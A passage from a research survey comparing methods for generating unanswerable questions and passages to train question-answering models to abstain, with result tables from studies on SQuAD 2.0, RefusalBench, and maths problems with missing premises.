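| Main generator | 65% | 2.95 | 1.9 |

The main generator's questions helped most, even though a third of them were answerable, while the retrieved questions had the most accurate labels but helped least. Closeness to the passage seems to have mattered more than label accuracy. However, training ended with a second round on the original SQuAD 2.0 data alone, which may have hidden some of the harm from wrong labels. The generator may also have had an advantage because it had learned from SQuAD 2.0 questions and the test used more of them.

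Its questions also had an obvious trace, since 54 in a sample of 100 depended on a negation such as "never" or "no longer". If answerable questions never contained such words, a rule of refusing whenever one appeared would be correct on 77% of a set split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions, without using the passages.

Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, asked whether this task needed a trained generator at all. Their program replaces one noun, verb or adjective with its opposite, or one name or date with another of the same type from the passage. It takes fewer than 150 lines of code. They compared it with Zhu and colleagues' questions and with CRQDA, a larger generator that rewrites questions under constraints. Each set was an addition to the SQuAD 2.0 training data for BERT-large:

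| Added questions | Number | Judged unanswerable | Judged related | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 81.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues' generator | 69,090 | 56% | 98% | 81.0 |
| CRQDA | 124,085 | 91% | 61% | 82.0 |
| Antonym swaps | 34,180 | 78% (both swaps) | 97% (both swaps) | 82.4 |
| Entity swaps | 47,624 | 78% (both swaps) | 97% (both swaps) | 83.6 |

Entity swaps beat CRQDA by 1.6 points with fewer than half as many questions. CRQDA's labels were more accurate, but many of its questions were barely readable, such as "What are the only native mammals are found in?What?" Zhu and colleagues' questions gave no gain here, perhaps because this training lacked the second round on clean data. From the two experiments together, it seems that a useful question has to be both related to the passage and really unanswerable, and that a method that fails badly at either helps little.

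Gautam and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal samples of 100 to 10,000 questions per method, and entity swaps did as well as the generators or better. Every method lowered scores on answerable questions somewhat, but 5,000 entity swaps lowered them only slightly while greatly improving scores on unanswerable questions.

The benefit was smaller for stronger models. Entity swaps added 3.0 points for BERT-base and 2.4 for BERT-large but slightly lowered the score of RoBERTa-large, a stronger model of the same type. This experiment gives no evidence that the swaps would help a current language model that has already trained on a wide range of questions.

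Swaps can also leave evidence for an answer in the passage. One passage says that a video game came out in North America in November 2006 and in Japan the following month. If "Japan" replaces "North America" in the question, a reader can still work out the answer with simple arithmetic, just as they can work out the bridge's opening year from the anniversary.

Fu, Godbole and Jia (2023), in *SCENE*, let the model in training label the edited questions itself:

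1. A program hides random words in an answerable question, and a language model fills the gaps.
2. A second model judges whether the new question means the same as the old one.
3. The model in training answers both questions. If its replies conflict with the paraphrase judgement, or if it gives the same wrong answer to both, the program drops the example.
4. Otherwise the model's reply to the new question, often "unanswerable", becomes the training target.

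Some edited questions therefore stay answerable. When Fu and colleagues kept only the unanswerable ones, F1 on answerable questions fell from 61.7 to 49.4 on ACE-whQA, a set of questions about news events that was not used in training. They suspect that the model had learned to detect the edits themselves. Answerable edits thus serve the same purpose as the incomplete but answerable spectra described earlier.

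### Passages from elsewhere

Random passages are the easiest unanswerable contexts to produce, and DisentQA's results showed that models learn to reject them almost perfectly. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) found that this skill hardly carries over to related passages that don't answer the question. They trained T5-XL on DisentQA's original and random passages, then tested it on ChatGPT-written passages that either discussed the question without giving the answer or mentioned the answer in an unrelated setting. For a question about the actor who plays King Joffrey, one passage praises the performance without naming anyone, and another describes the actor, Jack Gleeson, walking through Dublin.

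| Unanswerable training examples | Refused: random passages | Refused: passages about the question | Refused: passages that mention the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 questions | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The first model had evidently learned to refuse when the passage and the question had different subjects. Adding SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions removed that shortcut, because their subject always matches the passage. Abdumalikov and colleagues do not report how many answerable questions the second model refused, so part of the gain could come from refusing too often. Their passages on the same subject as the question may also be unusually easy once a model looks for an answer in them. The passage praising Joffrey's actor, for example, names nobody, so it contains no plausible wrong answer.

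Retrieved passages are closer to what a search system supplies, and both GRACE and RSRR used distractors in their insufficient contexts. However, a distractor may contain the answer. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) examined this problem in data for training search systems, where each question comes with a list of supposedly unhelpful passages. In the web-search collection MS MARCO, as many as 56% of the training examples listed at least one passage that was actually relevant. The lowest share in any collection was about 3%.

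These lists usually hold more than a dozen passages, so the error rate for a single passage is much lower than 56%. But a context is insufficient only if every passage in it lacks the answer. If each of *n* distractors has an independent chance *f* of containing the answer, the "insufficient" label is right with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At *f* = 3%, the label is wrong 14% of the time with five distractors and 26% of the time with ten.

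In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) guard against this in a dataset about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. When they remove a supporting passage from section 5.7.3 of the source book, for example, they also exclude the rest of section 5.7 from the distractors. This makes the "unanswerable" label more reliable but removes the passages most likely to mislead a model. Deletion reduces this conflict because the remaining text is already close to the answer, though the label can still be wrong if that text repeats the deleted fact.

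### Training on one kind and testing on another

Fu and colleagues used RoBERTa-base to compare passage pairing, edited questions and human-written questions. All the sets included the same answerable questions from SQuAD. Their word-overlap method chose the most similar passage that did not contain the answer string. The last column covers ACE-whQA questions whose passage contains a plausible wrong answer.

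| Unanswerable training examples | SQuAD 2.0: answerable, F1 | SQuAD 2.0: refused correctly | ACE-whQA: answerable, F1 | ACE-whQA: refused correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 0% | 86.8 | 1.1% |
| Random passages | 91.3 | 3.4% | 78.0 | 46.3% |
| Word-overlap passages | 85.5 | 43.1% | 65.4 | 68.1% |
| Random passages and edited questions | 86.5 | 40.8% | 65.1 | 69.7% |
| Word-overlap passages and edited questions | 81.4 | 62.2% | 61.7 | 73.8% |
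| Human-written questions | 84.6 | 81.8% | 78.6 | 31.7% |

Training on human-written questions worked best by far when the test questions were of the same kind. On ACE-whQA, however, the model trained on them refused less than a third of the unanswerable questions, while the model trained on word-overlap passages refused 68.1%. The word-overlap model also did worse on answerable questions, but its passages taught it something that the human-written questions had not, beyond refusing more often. If the model trained on human-written questions had withheld answers at random until it refused 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, its score on answerable questions would have fallen to about 37, far below the word-overlap model's 65.4.

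Combining word-overlap passages with edited questions worked better on SQuAD 2.0 than using either of two sets that relied mainly on one method. This may be because models learn different things from the two methods, but the combined set also contained more unanswerable examples than word-overlap pairing alone.

Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, tested transfer in both directions. Their second training set came from Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *AGent*, who had matched SQuAD's answerable questions with new passages that lacked the answers. The results average three models, with five training runs each:

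| Unanswerable training examples | Answerable questions, F1 | Refused: SQuAD 2.0 questions | Refused: re-matched passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 questions | 83.3 | 76.1% | 47.3% |
| Re-matched passages | 86.2 | 27.4% | 78.8% |

Models trained on one kind of example did well on that kind and poorly on the other, and the drop was larger for models trained on re-matched passages. Tran and colleagues reported that their data gave results comparable to SQuAD 2.0's on several tests. That may be true on average over many tests, but the average hides a large weakness on altered questions.

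Tran and Kretchmar also found that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 learn a shortcut, which they describe as refusing at any sign of a contradiction. In one example, the passage says that the Colorado River lies to the east, and the question asks for the body of water to the east. They added an ungrammatical sentence that gives "Sea" as the name of the body of water "to the not east", so the right answer is still the Colorado River. When sentences like this were added, the models' F1 fell from 83.3 to 29.7. Models trained on re-matched passages fell from 86.2 to 42.8, so the problem isn't limited to edited questions.

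They changed the loss function and gave about a fifth of the answerable examples a second correct answer elsewhere in the passage. With both changes, the average drop from this and a similar attack shrank from 40.7 points to 13.2. With the new loss function alone it was 41.3, so the improvement depended on the second answers. In ordinary training data, each question has one answer or none, so a model can treat a second matching sentence as a sign that something is wrong. The new loss function mainly helped with re-matched passages, where it raised correct refusals from 47.3% to 61.7% even without the second answers.

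Passages with the evidence deleted keep a natural question, as re-matched passages do, and stay very close to an answerable example, as SQuAD 2.0 questions do. Deletion does not make the passage contradict the question, so it probably does less to teach a model to treat contradictions as a signal to refuse. For the same reason, it gives the model little practice with questions that get a detail wrong.

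### Questions and edits from newer language models

Recent language models can write unanswerable questions without starting from an answerable one. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, which writes six kinds of unanswerable request for any collection of documents. A request may be too vague, assume something false, make no sense, call for something the system being tested cannot produce, such as a photo, raise a safety concern, or ask for a fact outside the collection. For the last kind, UAEval4RAG writes a question from a recent news article, searches the collection and checks that no result answers it. In samples from two collections, three of the researchers judged that 92% of the requests fitted their category.

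Deletion does not produce questions like the first five kinds. *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to write 3,048 unanswerable questions that require several facts, and compared them with UAEval4RAG's questions. Both projects built tests for existing systems, so neither shows what a model would learn from training on such questions.

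*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2024) used model-written questions for training. The first steps of its method resemble deletion. A language model lists the main claims in a news article, a program hides a third of them, and the language model guesses the hidden claims without seeing the article. After several rounds, the program discards guesses that the article supports, and the model turns the rest into questions. For the bridge passage, the model might invent the claim that drivers paid a toll in 1936 and turn it into the question about the toll.

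Human annotators checked 216 answerable and unanswerable questions and found 94.9% of the labels correct. The unanswerable questions were still closely related to their source articles. When five search systems searched 2,000 articles, the best one ranked the source article first for 56% of these questions. Generating all of the roughly 19,000 questions cost around $80, or 0.4 cents each. Workers for SQuAD 2.0 cost about sixty times as much per question.

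Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activations of three language models to detect the unanswerable questions. With a classifier, Llama 3.2 3B did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B did when simply asked. They left fine-tuning the answering model to future work.

However, their prompts may create a shortcut. The prompt for filtering out answerable questions has the model check whether a question mentions people, places or organisations that aren't in the document, and the prompt for writing answerable questions forbids such mentions. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting names missing from the document, and the human-checked test set would not expose this because the same prompts produced it. Such a classifier might wrongly label "When did Harrow Bridge open?" answerable after the dates are deleted from the passage, because the passage still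 names the bridge.

*RefusalBench* provides some evidence on which flaws language models can produce reliably. Four models edited questions and passages to create six types of flaw, and the same four models checked all the edits. On the single-passage data, more than 95% of the edits that introduced a contradiction passed. For missing information and ambiguity, only about 75–85% passed, even for the better generators. Removing a fact cleanly seems harder for these models than adding a visible flaw, which fits the failure rate of PFaithBench's rewritten passages. The models also passed 91.0% of their own edits on average but only 82.1% of one another's, so a generator should not be the only model that checks its edits.

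### The methods side by side

The label figures below come from different studies and are only roughly comparable. For human-written SQuAD 2.0 questions alone, three separate checks of about 100 questions each gave figures of 83%, 93% and 95%.

| Method | Labels judged right | Closeness to the answerable version | Requirements and cost | Possible trace | Failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
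| Deletion | 76% of PFaithBench's single-passage rewrites | Same question, nearly the same passage | Known evidence and a program or model to remove it | Gap or shorter passage | Missing facts |
| Human-written questions | 83–95% | Same passage, often a similar question | Paid writers, at least 25 cents each | Negations and exclusions | Missing facts, altered details, false assumptions |
| Antonym and entity swaps | 78% | Same passage, one changed word or name | Answerable questions and a short program | Unlikely combinations of words | Altered details, some false assumptions |
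| Model-written questions | About 95% in ELOQ | Same passage, new question | Documents and a language model, about 0.4 cents each in ELOQ | Names missing from the passage | Any kind that a prompt can describe |
| Random passages | Not measured, presumably almost all | Same question, unrelated passage | Answerable questions only | Different subject | Searches that miss the subject |
| Retrieved passages | Depends on the collection | Same question, related passage | Answerable questions and a search system | Fewer shared words | Searches that miss the evidence |

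Deletion is the only method here that requires knowing where the evidence is. This is easy with datasets such as HotpotQA, which mark it, but a company with unmarked manuals can generate questions more easily than it can find and remove every copy of a fact. If a language model finds the evidence, deleting it should take about as much work as generating a question, though a thorough check for leftover evidence adds more.

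Self-labelling keeps SCENE inexpensive, but it would work badly for deletions because the model may still answer from memory. *SELD* (2026) reports that, after deletions in MuSiQue, models still gave the original answer to 18.3–22.4% of the questions they had answered correctly from the original context, counting only those where the reply to the unanswerable version was usable. A self-labelling program would mark those altered contexts as answerable.

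### The missing head-to-head test

No published experiment seems to have compared training a model on deletions with training the same model on an equal number of model-written questions. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one of the closest recent studies, trained a model on matched versions of each question, with the supporting evidence present, accompanied by conflicting evidence, or removed. On three multi-hop datasets, this model gave unsupported answers over 60 percentage points less often than a model whose training focused on conflicts, and it was equally accurate when the evidence was present.

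The effect is large, but the rival training apparently had no examples with a refusal as the target. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute over-answering to training that sets no target for unsupported contexts. Generated unanswerable questions would also have supplied that target. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* also compares ways to teach abstention, such as refusing whole questions or individual words, rather than sources of unanswerable examples. The pairing experiment with PFaithBench's data varied how the examples were mixed, but not whether the passage or the question had changed.

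In the older studies, unanswerable examples that closely resembled an answerable version prepared models much better than random passages did. Deletion should have the same advantage if the cut is small and the label is right. Altering only the questions or only the passages is risky, because in the transfer results, models trained on altered questions often missed absent evidence, and models trained on new passages often missed altered questions. Neither result shows how deletion compares with a good modern question generator, because the studies paired questions with different passages instead of deleting evidence, and the altered questions came from people or simple programs.

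A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could take 2,000 answerable questions with their passages and build three training sets of equal size. One would add 2,000 passages with the evidence deleted, another would add 2,000 model-written questions about the full passages, and the third would add 1,000 of each. People would have to check the labels in all three sets, because differences in label accuracy could otherwise determine the result. Every set would use the same model, refusal wording and training method. The evaluation would need to include real search failures, human-written questions with altered details, and enough answerable questions to measure over-abstention.

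*NeoQA* (2025) already offers much of the test material. Its news events are invented, so a model cannot answer from memory. Some of its questions lack a necessary article, and others rest on a false premise. Its main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model that always refuses scores zero. If training on the mixed set gave better results on both kinds of question, a larger number of examples could not be the reason, as it could have been with SCENE's combined training.

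## Does the learned refusal extend to other missing evidence?

Deleting the evidence leaves a passage that is accurate but lacks the needed fact. Real passages can fail in other ways, such as by giving two different dates, giving a wrong date, or answering only half of the user's question. The transfer results for rewritten questions and re-matched passages suggest that a model trained on one kind of failure may do poorly on another.

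Most research on these other situations tests models that were not trained on deletions, so it can show which situations a model handles differently but not how far deletion training carries over. Studies of mathematics problems with a premise removed come closer to showing this, because they include models trained on the incomplete problems.

### Six kinds of flaw

*RefusalBench* sorts unanswerable questions into six categories, illustrated here with Harrow Bridge:

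| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing information | The passage gives neither date. |
| Contradiction | One sentence gives the opening year as 1936 and another as 1938. |
| Ambiguity | The passage describes a road bridge and a footbridge, both called Harrow Bridge, with different opening years. |
| False premise | The question asks when trains stopped crossing, but the bridge never carried a railway. |
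| Granularity mismatch | The question asks for average daily traffic, but the passage gives the count for one Sunday. |
| Epistemic mismatch | The question asks whether the bridge is more beautiful than the ferry was. |

Deleting evidence from the passage produces examples of the first category. Replacing "1936" with "the 1930s" would produce a granularity mismatch, but the other four categories require adding something to the passage or changing the question.

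The single-passage part of the test has 1,600 items based on 100 answerable questions. Each flaw has three intensity levels. At the lowest level, a careful reader can resolve the problem, so the model should still answer. At the other two, it should refuse and pick a code for the reason, and a refusal with the wrong code counts as an error.

Missing information was by far the easiest category for the leading models of 2025, which refused correctly on 76–98% of those items. The best score on granularity mismatches was 31.1%, from Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on missing information and less than 52% on every other category.

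These scores exaggerate the gap for anyone who needs only a refusal, not the right code. The models used "missing information" as a catch-all. It made up 25% of their predictions, though it was the right code for at most a sixth of the items, and it often replaced the codes for ambiguity and granularity. By one count in the paper, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it gave the right reason for just 54.1% of its refusals. It evidently detected problems more often than its scores suggest. Part of its high refusal rate on those questions reflects a general tendency to refuse, because it also refused 62.8% of the low-intensity questions. OpenAI's o4-mini refused only 17.8% of the low-intensity questions, and answered 21.5% of the questions it should have refused.

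Training a model to answer "The passage does not say" whenever evidence has been deleted could strengthen its habit of giving that reply to every kind of unanswerable question. The reply would be false for a passage that gives two opening years, and a reader who believed it would not learn that the sources disagree.

### A wrong date looks like evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing and misleading evidence on the same questions. Every context had five passages. In the missing condition, all five came from a search and lacked the answer. In the misleading condition, one was the correct passage with the answer replaced by a plausible wrong one, such as another singer's name, and the other four lacked the answer. Setiawan prompted three small, untrained models to use only the context and to abstain if it was insufficient. The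 table shows how often they answered anyway, on the 532 questions that allowed a clean replacement.

| Model | Natural Questions: missing | Misleading | HotpotQA: missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 1.0% | 43.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 71.3% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 74.3% | 0.9% | 27.9% |

On average, the models answered 41.6% of the misleading questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to first consider whether the evidence was sufficient lowered the average share they answered only to 37.8%.

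Whether these answers are failures is debatable. The models had instructions to answer only from the context, and no other passage contradicted the false one, so a reader who followed the instructions would give the planted answer. PFaithBench counts this as success on its altered passages, and KAFT and DisentQA train models to do it. The three models could have detected the error only from memory, and without any passages they answered just 12.0% of these questions correctly.

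So there is little reason to expect deletion training to help in the misleading condition, since it teaches a model to check whether the evidence is present, and the evidence is present there. HotpotQA may be a partial exception, because changing a name in one passage can break its connection to the next, and Setiawan suggests that models detect the inconsistency. A model trained on multi-hop deletions might learn to detect these broken connections more often, though nobody seems to have tested this.

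Setiawan also compared each answer with the one the model gave without passages, and had the model abstain if it had been confident in a different answer. This cut the average on misleading questions to 13.3%. The share of questions answered from good evidence also fell, from 79.3% to 33.4%, because the model's memory was unreliable and many correct answers were rejected. A separate program that checked whether any passage contradicted the remembered answer did better, with an average of 14.0% on misleading questions and 54.7% of questions answered from good evidence. It can't help when the model's memory contains the same error as the passage.

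### When the passage covers part of the question

Suppose a visitor asks when Harrow Bridge opened and what it replaced. Both dates have been deleted from the passage, but it still mentions that the bridge replaced a ferry. The best reply is that the bridge replaced a ferry and that the passage does not give the opening year. Refusing the whole question would withhold the part that the passage answers.

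*When the Knowledge Runs Out* tests this with three-part questions on subjects such as university admissions and UK immigration. It has five scenarios, each with six sets of reference material that cover one, two or all three parts of the question. Some sets could lead a model to a false inference. One includes the facts that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to care, but not what the payment buys, so a model may conclude that healthcare is then free for everyone.

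Given the material without instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama-3.1-8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to use only the material and say which parts it did not cover reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. Llama then also did not answer 7% of the parts it could have answered. Neither model needed training to distinguish the covered parts from the uncovered ones, at least in these 30 fairly simple cases.

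The models still made a less obvious error, in that they sometimes overstated the material, for instance by turning a score that "most programmes" require into the score needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, found such added claims in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. In a blind check of 30 parts, the author agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22, so the true rate is uncertain. Models similarly overlooked missing adverbs in Atanasova and colleagues' fact-checking data.

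Ordinary deletion training could make a model worse at handling questions that the passage only partly answers. Joren and colleagues count a partly sufficient context as insufficient, and a reward like Zhang and colleagues' then gives −1 to any answer, including a careful partial one. A model that refused whenever anything was missing would make no unsupported claims in the pilot, but it would withhold answers to 35 of the 50 parts that the passages cover. Writing a separate target for each part of the question and deleting the evidence for one part at a time would probably fix this.

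### Science papers, radiology reports and hidden pages

*Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024), an early study of this kind, removed the context from science questions or replaced it with one from a random question. On the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, included for comparison, GPT-4o abstained 5% of the time with the original passage, 40% with none and 100% with a random one. A passage on the wrong subject seems to show the model that the question depends on a text and that it has the wrong one. Without a passage, a model may treat the question as a test of memory. A passage with the evidence deleted gives neither cue, since it is present and on the right subject.

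The pattern did not hold everywhere. On BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, GPT-4o abstained 46% of the time without context, but none of the six models ever abstained with a random context. They tended to answer "no" instead, which is similar to the premise denials in the Minecraft test. Wen and colleagues found that yes-or-no questions generally interfere with abstention, but that can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o abstained on every answerable question in PubMedQA, another yes-or-no set, when the context was random.

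Evidence can be missing from a radiology report without anyone deleting it. For the RadQA dataset, physicians wrote questions from the referral without seeing the report, so about a quarter of the questions have no answer in the report. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, tested 13 models on 614 RadQA questions. Without examples in the prompt, the models answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of the unanswerable questions and declined between 5.7% and 20.2% of the answerable ones.

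They then added an unanswerable example to a prompt that already had two answerable ones. Over-abstention rose in 12 of the 13 models, from 10.5% to 14.2% on average, while false answers fell from 17.1% to 14.3%. Together, the models gave 272 fewer answers to answerable questions, and about three quarters of the lost answers had been good. False answers fell by a net 55, with 34 of that reduction from one model, Llama 4 Scout.

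That is a poor trade, but the models did not withdraw answers at random. They withdrew about 16% of their false answers, on balance, and about 4% of their answers to answerable questions. The example therefore helped them distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but most of the withdrawn answers were to answerable questions because those were much more common. This was a single example in a prompt, so the result is weak evidence about what thousands of training examples would do.

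In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) created unanswerable questions about longer documents by masking the relevant text, hiding whole pages, altering figures, adding contradictory captions or asking about periods the documents didn't cover. With a standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on only 17.0% of the unanswerable questions. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and described consequences for wrong answers, it abstained on 86.4% of questions with evidence removed, 71.4% with evidence altered, 64.8% about other periods and 37.6% with contradictions.

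Removed evidence was the easiest case here, as in RefusalBench. But when Madhusudhan and colleagues tested single images, masking or cropping the relevant part was the hardest case. Models abstained 26.2% of the time, compared with 78.5% when the question was rewritten to ask for something unavailable. The researchers explain both results by how explicit the flaw is. A hidden page is an obvious gap, while a partly masked diagram still looks usable.

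If they are right, a careful deletion from a passage is more like the masked diagram, because removing "in 1936" leaves an ordinary sentence with no visible gap. High scores on hidden pages are then weak evidence of how well a model handles seamless deletions, and a model trained on conspicuous gaps may learn to look for them.

### Missing premises in mathematics

Removing a premise from a mathematics problem can leave it without a single answer, much as removing a fact from a passage can make a question unanswerable. One competition problem describes consecutive whole numbers, beginning with 1, on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The list must have run from 1 to 69, and the erased number must be 7. Without the words "beginning with 1", the list could also have run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased.

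Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, report that a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed a list of 18 numbers and answered 37. To counter this, they had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable. It could delete key information, make it vague, introduce impossible conditions, refer to something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. Two of the authors reviewed a sample and judged 86.9% of the changes correct, though their agreement was only moderate.

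They then replaced 10% of the training problems with these unanswerable ones. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, or for "I don't know" when the problem was unanswerable, and 0 for anything else.

| Model | Unanswerable maths refused: ordinary RL | With 10% unanswerable | Unknowable facts refused: ordinary RL | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
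| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

The last two columns come from SelfAware, whose questions have no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. The three larger models learned to refuse these too after training on mathematics, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the training teaches models to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all five of their tests with answerable questions were mathematical, and a model that had learned to refuse any question outside mathematics would get the same score on SelfAware. The experiment therefore shows that refusals spread beyond mathematics, but not that they spread only to unanswerable questions.

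Accuracy in mathematics fell modestly, by up to 5 points on school-level word problems and by 3 to 10 points on a 40-problem competition set. The 1.5B model had the largest drop on the competition set, which needless refusals can't explain because it had barely learned to refuse. Gu and colleagues found no such loss when they trained on questions with missing premises. On 450 hard competition problems, the share solved within eight attempts rose slightly, and the written reasoning became shorter and less hesitant.

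Because five methods were mixed, we also cannot tell how much deletion contributed. Li and Gu's training on a single payphone question is clearer evidence, because the gain depended on one missing sentence. Training on two other, solvable problems brought no such gain.

Outside competitions, people often leave out premises and expect others to fill them in. *RealFin* (2026) removes necessary premises from multiple-choice finance questions and finds that models often choose a specific option even when "None of the above" is correct. Some of those choices may reflect a convention that an expert would also assume. The original answer can then be a sensible guess even though it doesn't follow from the text, and a test that still counts it as correct gives the model credit for the assumption.

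A model can avoid silently assuming a missing premise without refusing to answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models to prefer asking for the premise, or answering conditionally, over a generic refusal. For the blackboard problem, a conditional reply would be "If the list began with 1, the erased number is 7." This is useful to someone who forgot to mention the starting number, and it makes the assumption visible to everyone else.

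### Is naming the gap better evidence than "I don't know"?

A model can produce a fixed refusal after merely noticing a short text or an odd phrase, because the refusal is the same whatever is missing. To name the missing premise, the model usually has to work out what the problem requires. *Abstain-R1*, whose scores on the Minecraft questions appeared earlier, rewards the model for naming the missing premise.

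Training began with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked examples, including replies that named the missing information. Reinforcement learning on Shi and colleagues' data followed, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable. Apart from a point for the right format, the model earned 0.3 for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem and another 0.7 if a small language model judged that its explanation matched a reference. For example, one problem asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A refusal that blames the range of *x* would earn 0.3, while one that points to *y* would earn 1. The model lost a point for refusing an answerable problem.

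The table compares versions with parts of the training removed. The fourth column divides the third by the second.

| Version | Unanswerable: refused | Refused and named the gap | Share of refusals that named it | Answerable: refused | Answerable: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 9.4% | 0.6% | 6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 13% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
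| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 71% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Both, no reward for naming | 64.5% | 50.2% | 78% | 17.2% | 55.9% |
| Both, no unanswerable examples | 4.4% | 3.1% | 70% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 81% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

The model trained only with reinforcement learning refused almost as many unanswerable questions as Abstain-R1 but could rarely name what was missing. The two would score about equally on a test that only counted refusals. Most of the ability to name what was missing came from the worked examples, and the special reward added only about 5 points.

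The table also shows that the same training without unanswerable examples reached 67.5% accuracy on answerable questions, about 10 points more than Abstain-R1. This loss is not visible when Abstain-R1 is compared only with the untrained model. The results also cannot show transfer from mathematics alone, because the worked examples already covered reading comprehension, fact-checking and medicine.

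A model may recognize a gap without naming it. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B refused 47.2% of the unanswerable questions but named the gap in only 2.3%. With five examples in the prompt, it refused about as often (45.9%) but named the gap in 36.7%. Evidently it could already identify many of the gaps, and the examples showed it that an explanation was wanted. A correct explanation is therefore good evidence that the model understood what was missing, but a refusal without an explanation is weak evidence either way. Language models judge the explanations by comparing them with a reference, so they may reject a valid explanation that the reference doesn't mention.

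When the evidence has been deleted from a passage, the value of explaining a refusal depends on the question. If the question is when Harrow Bridge opened, the explanation "The passage does not give the opening year" only restates the question. A model could write that without reading the passage, so rewarding it would add almost nothing over rewarding a fixed refusal.

Questions that need several facts are more revealing. For "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", one version of the passage could omit who the first President was, and another could omit who came next. The right explanation for declining would differ between the two versions. A model that names the missing fact in each version, and answers when both facts are present, has almost certainly read the passage for what the question requires. Datasets such as MuSiQue already record which facts each question needs, so researchers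 could build this test, or a reward based on it, without writing new questions.
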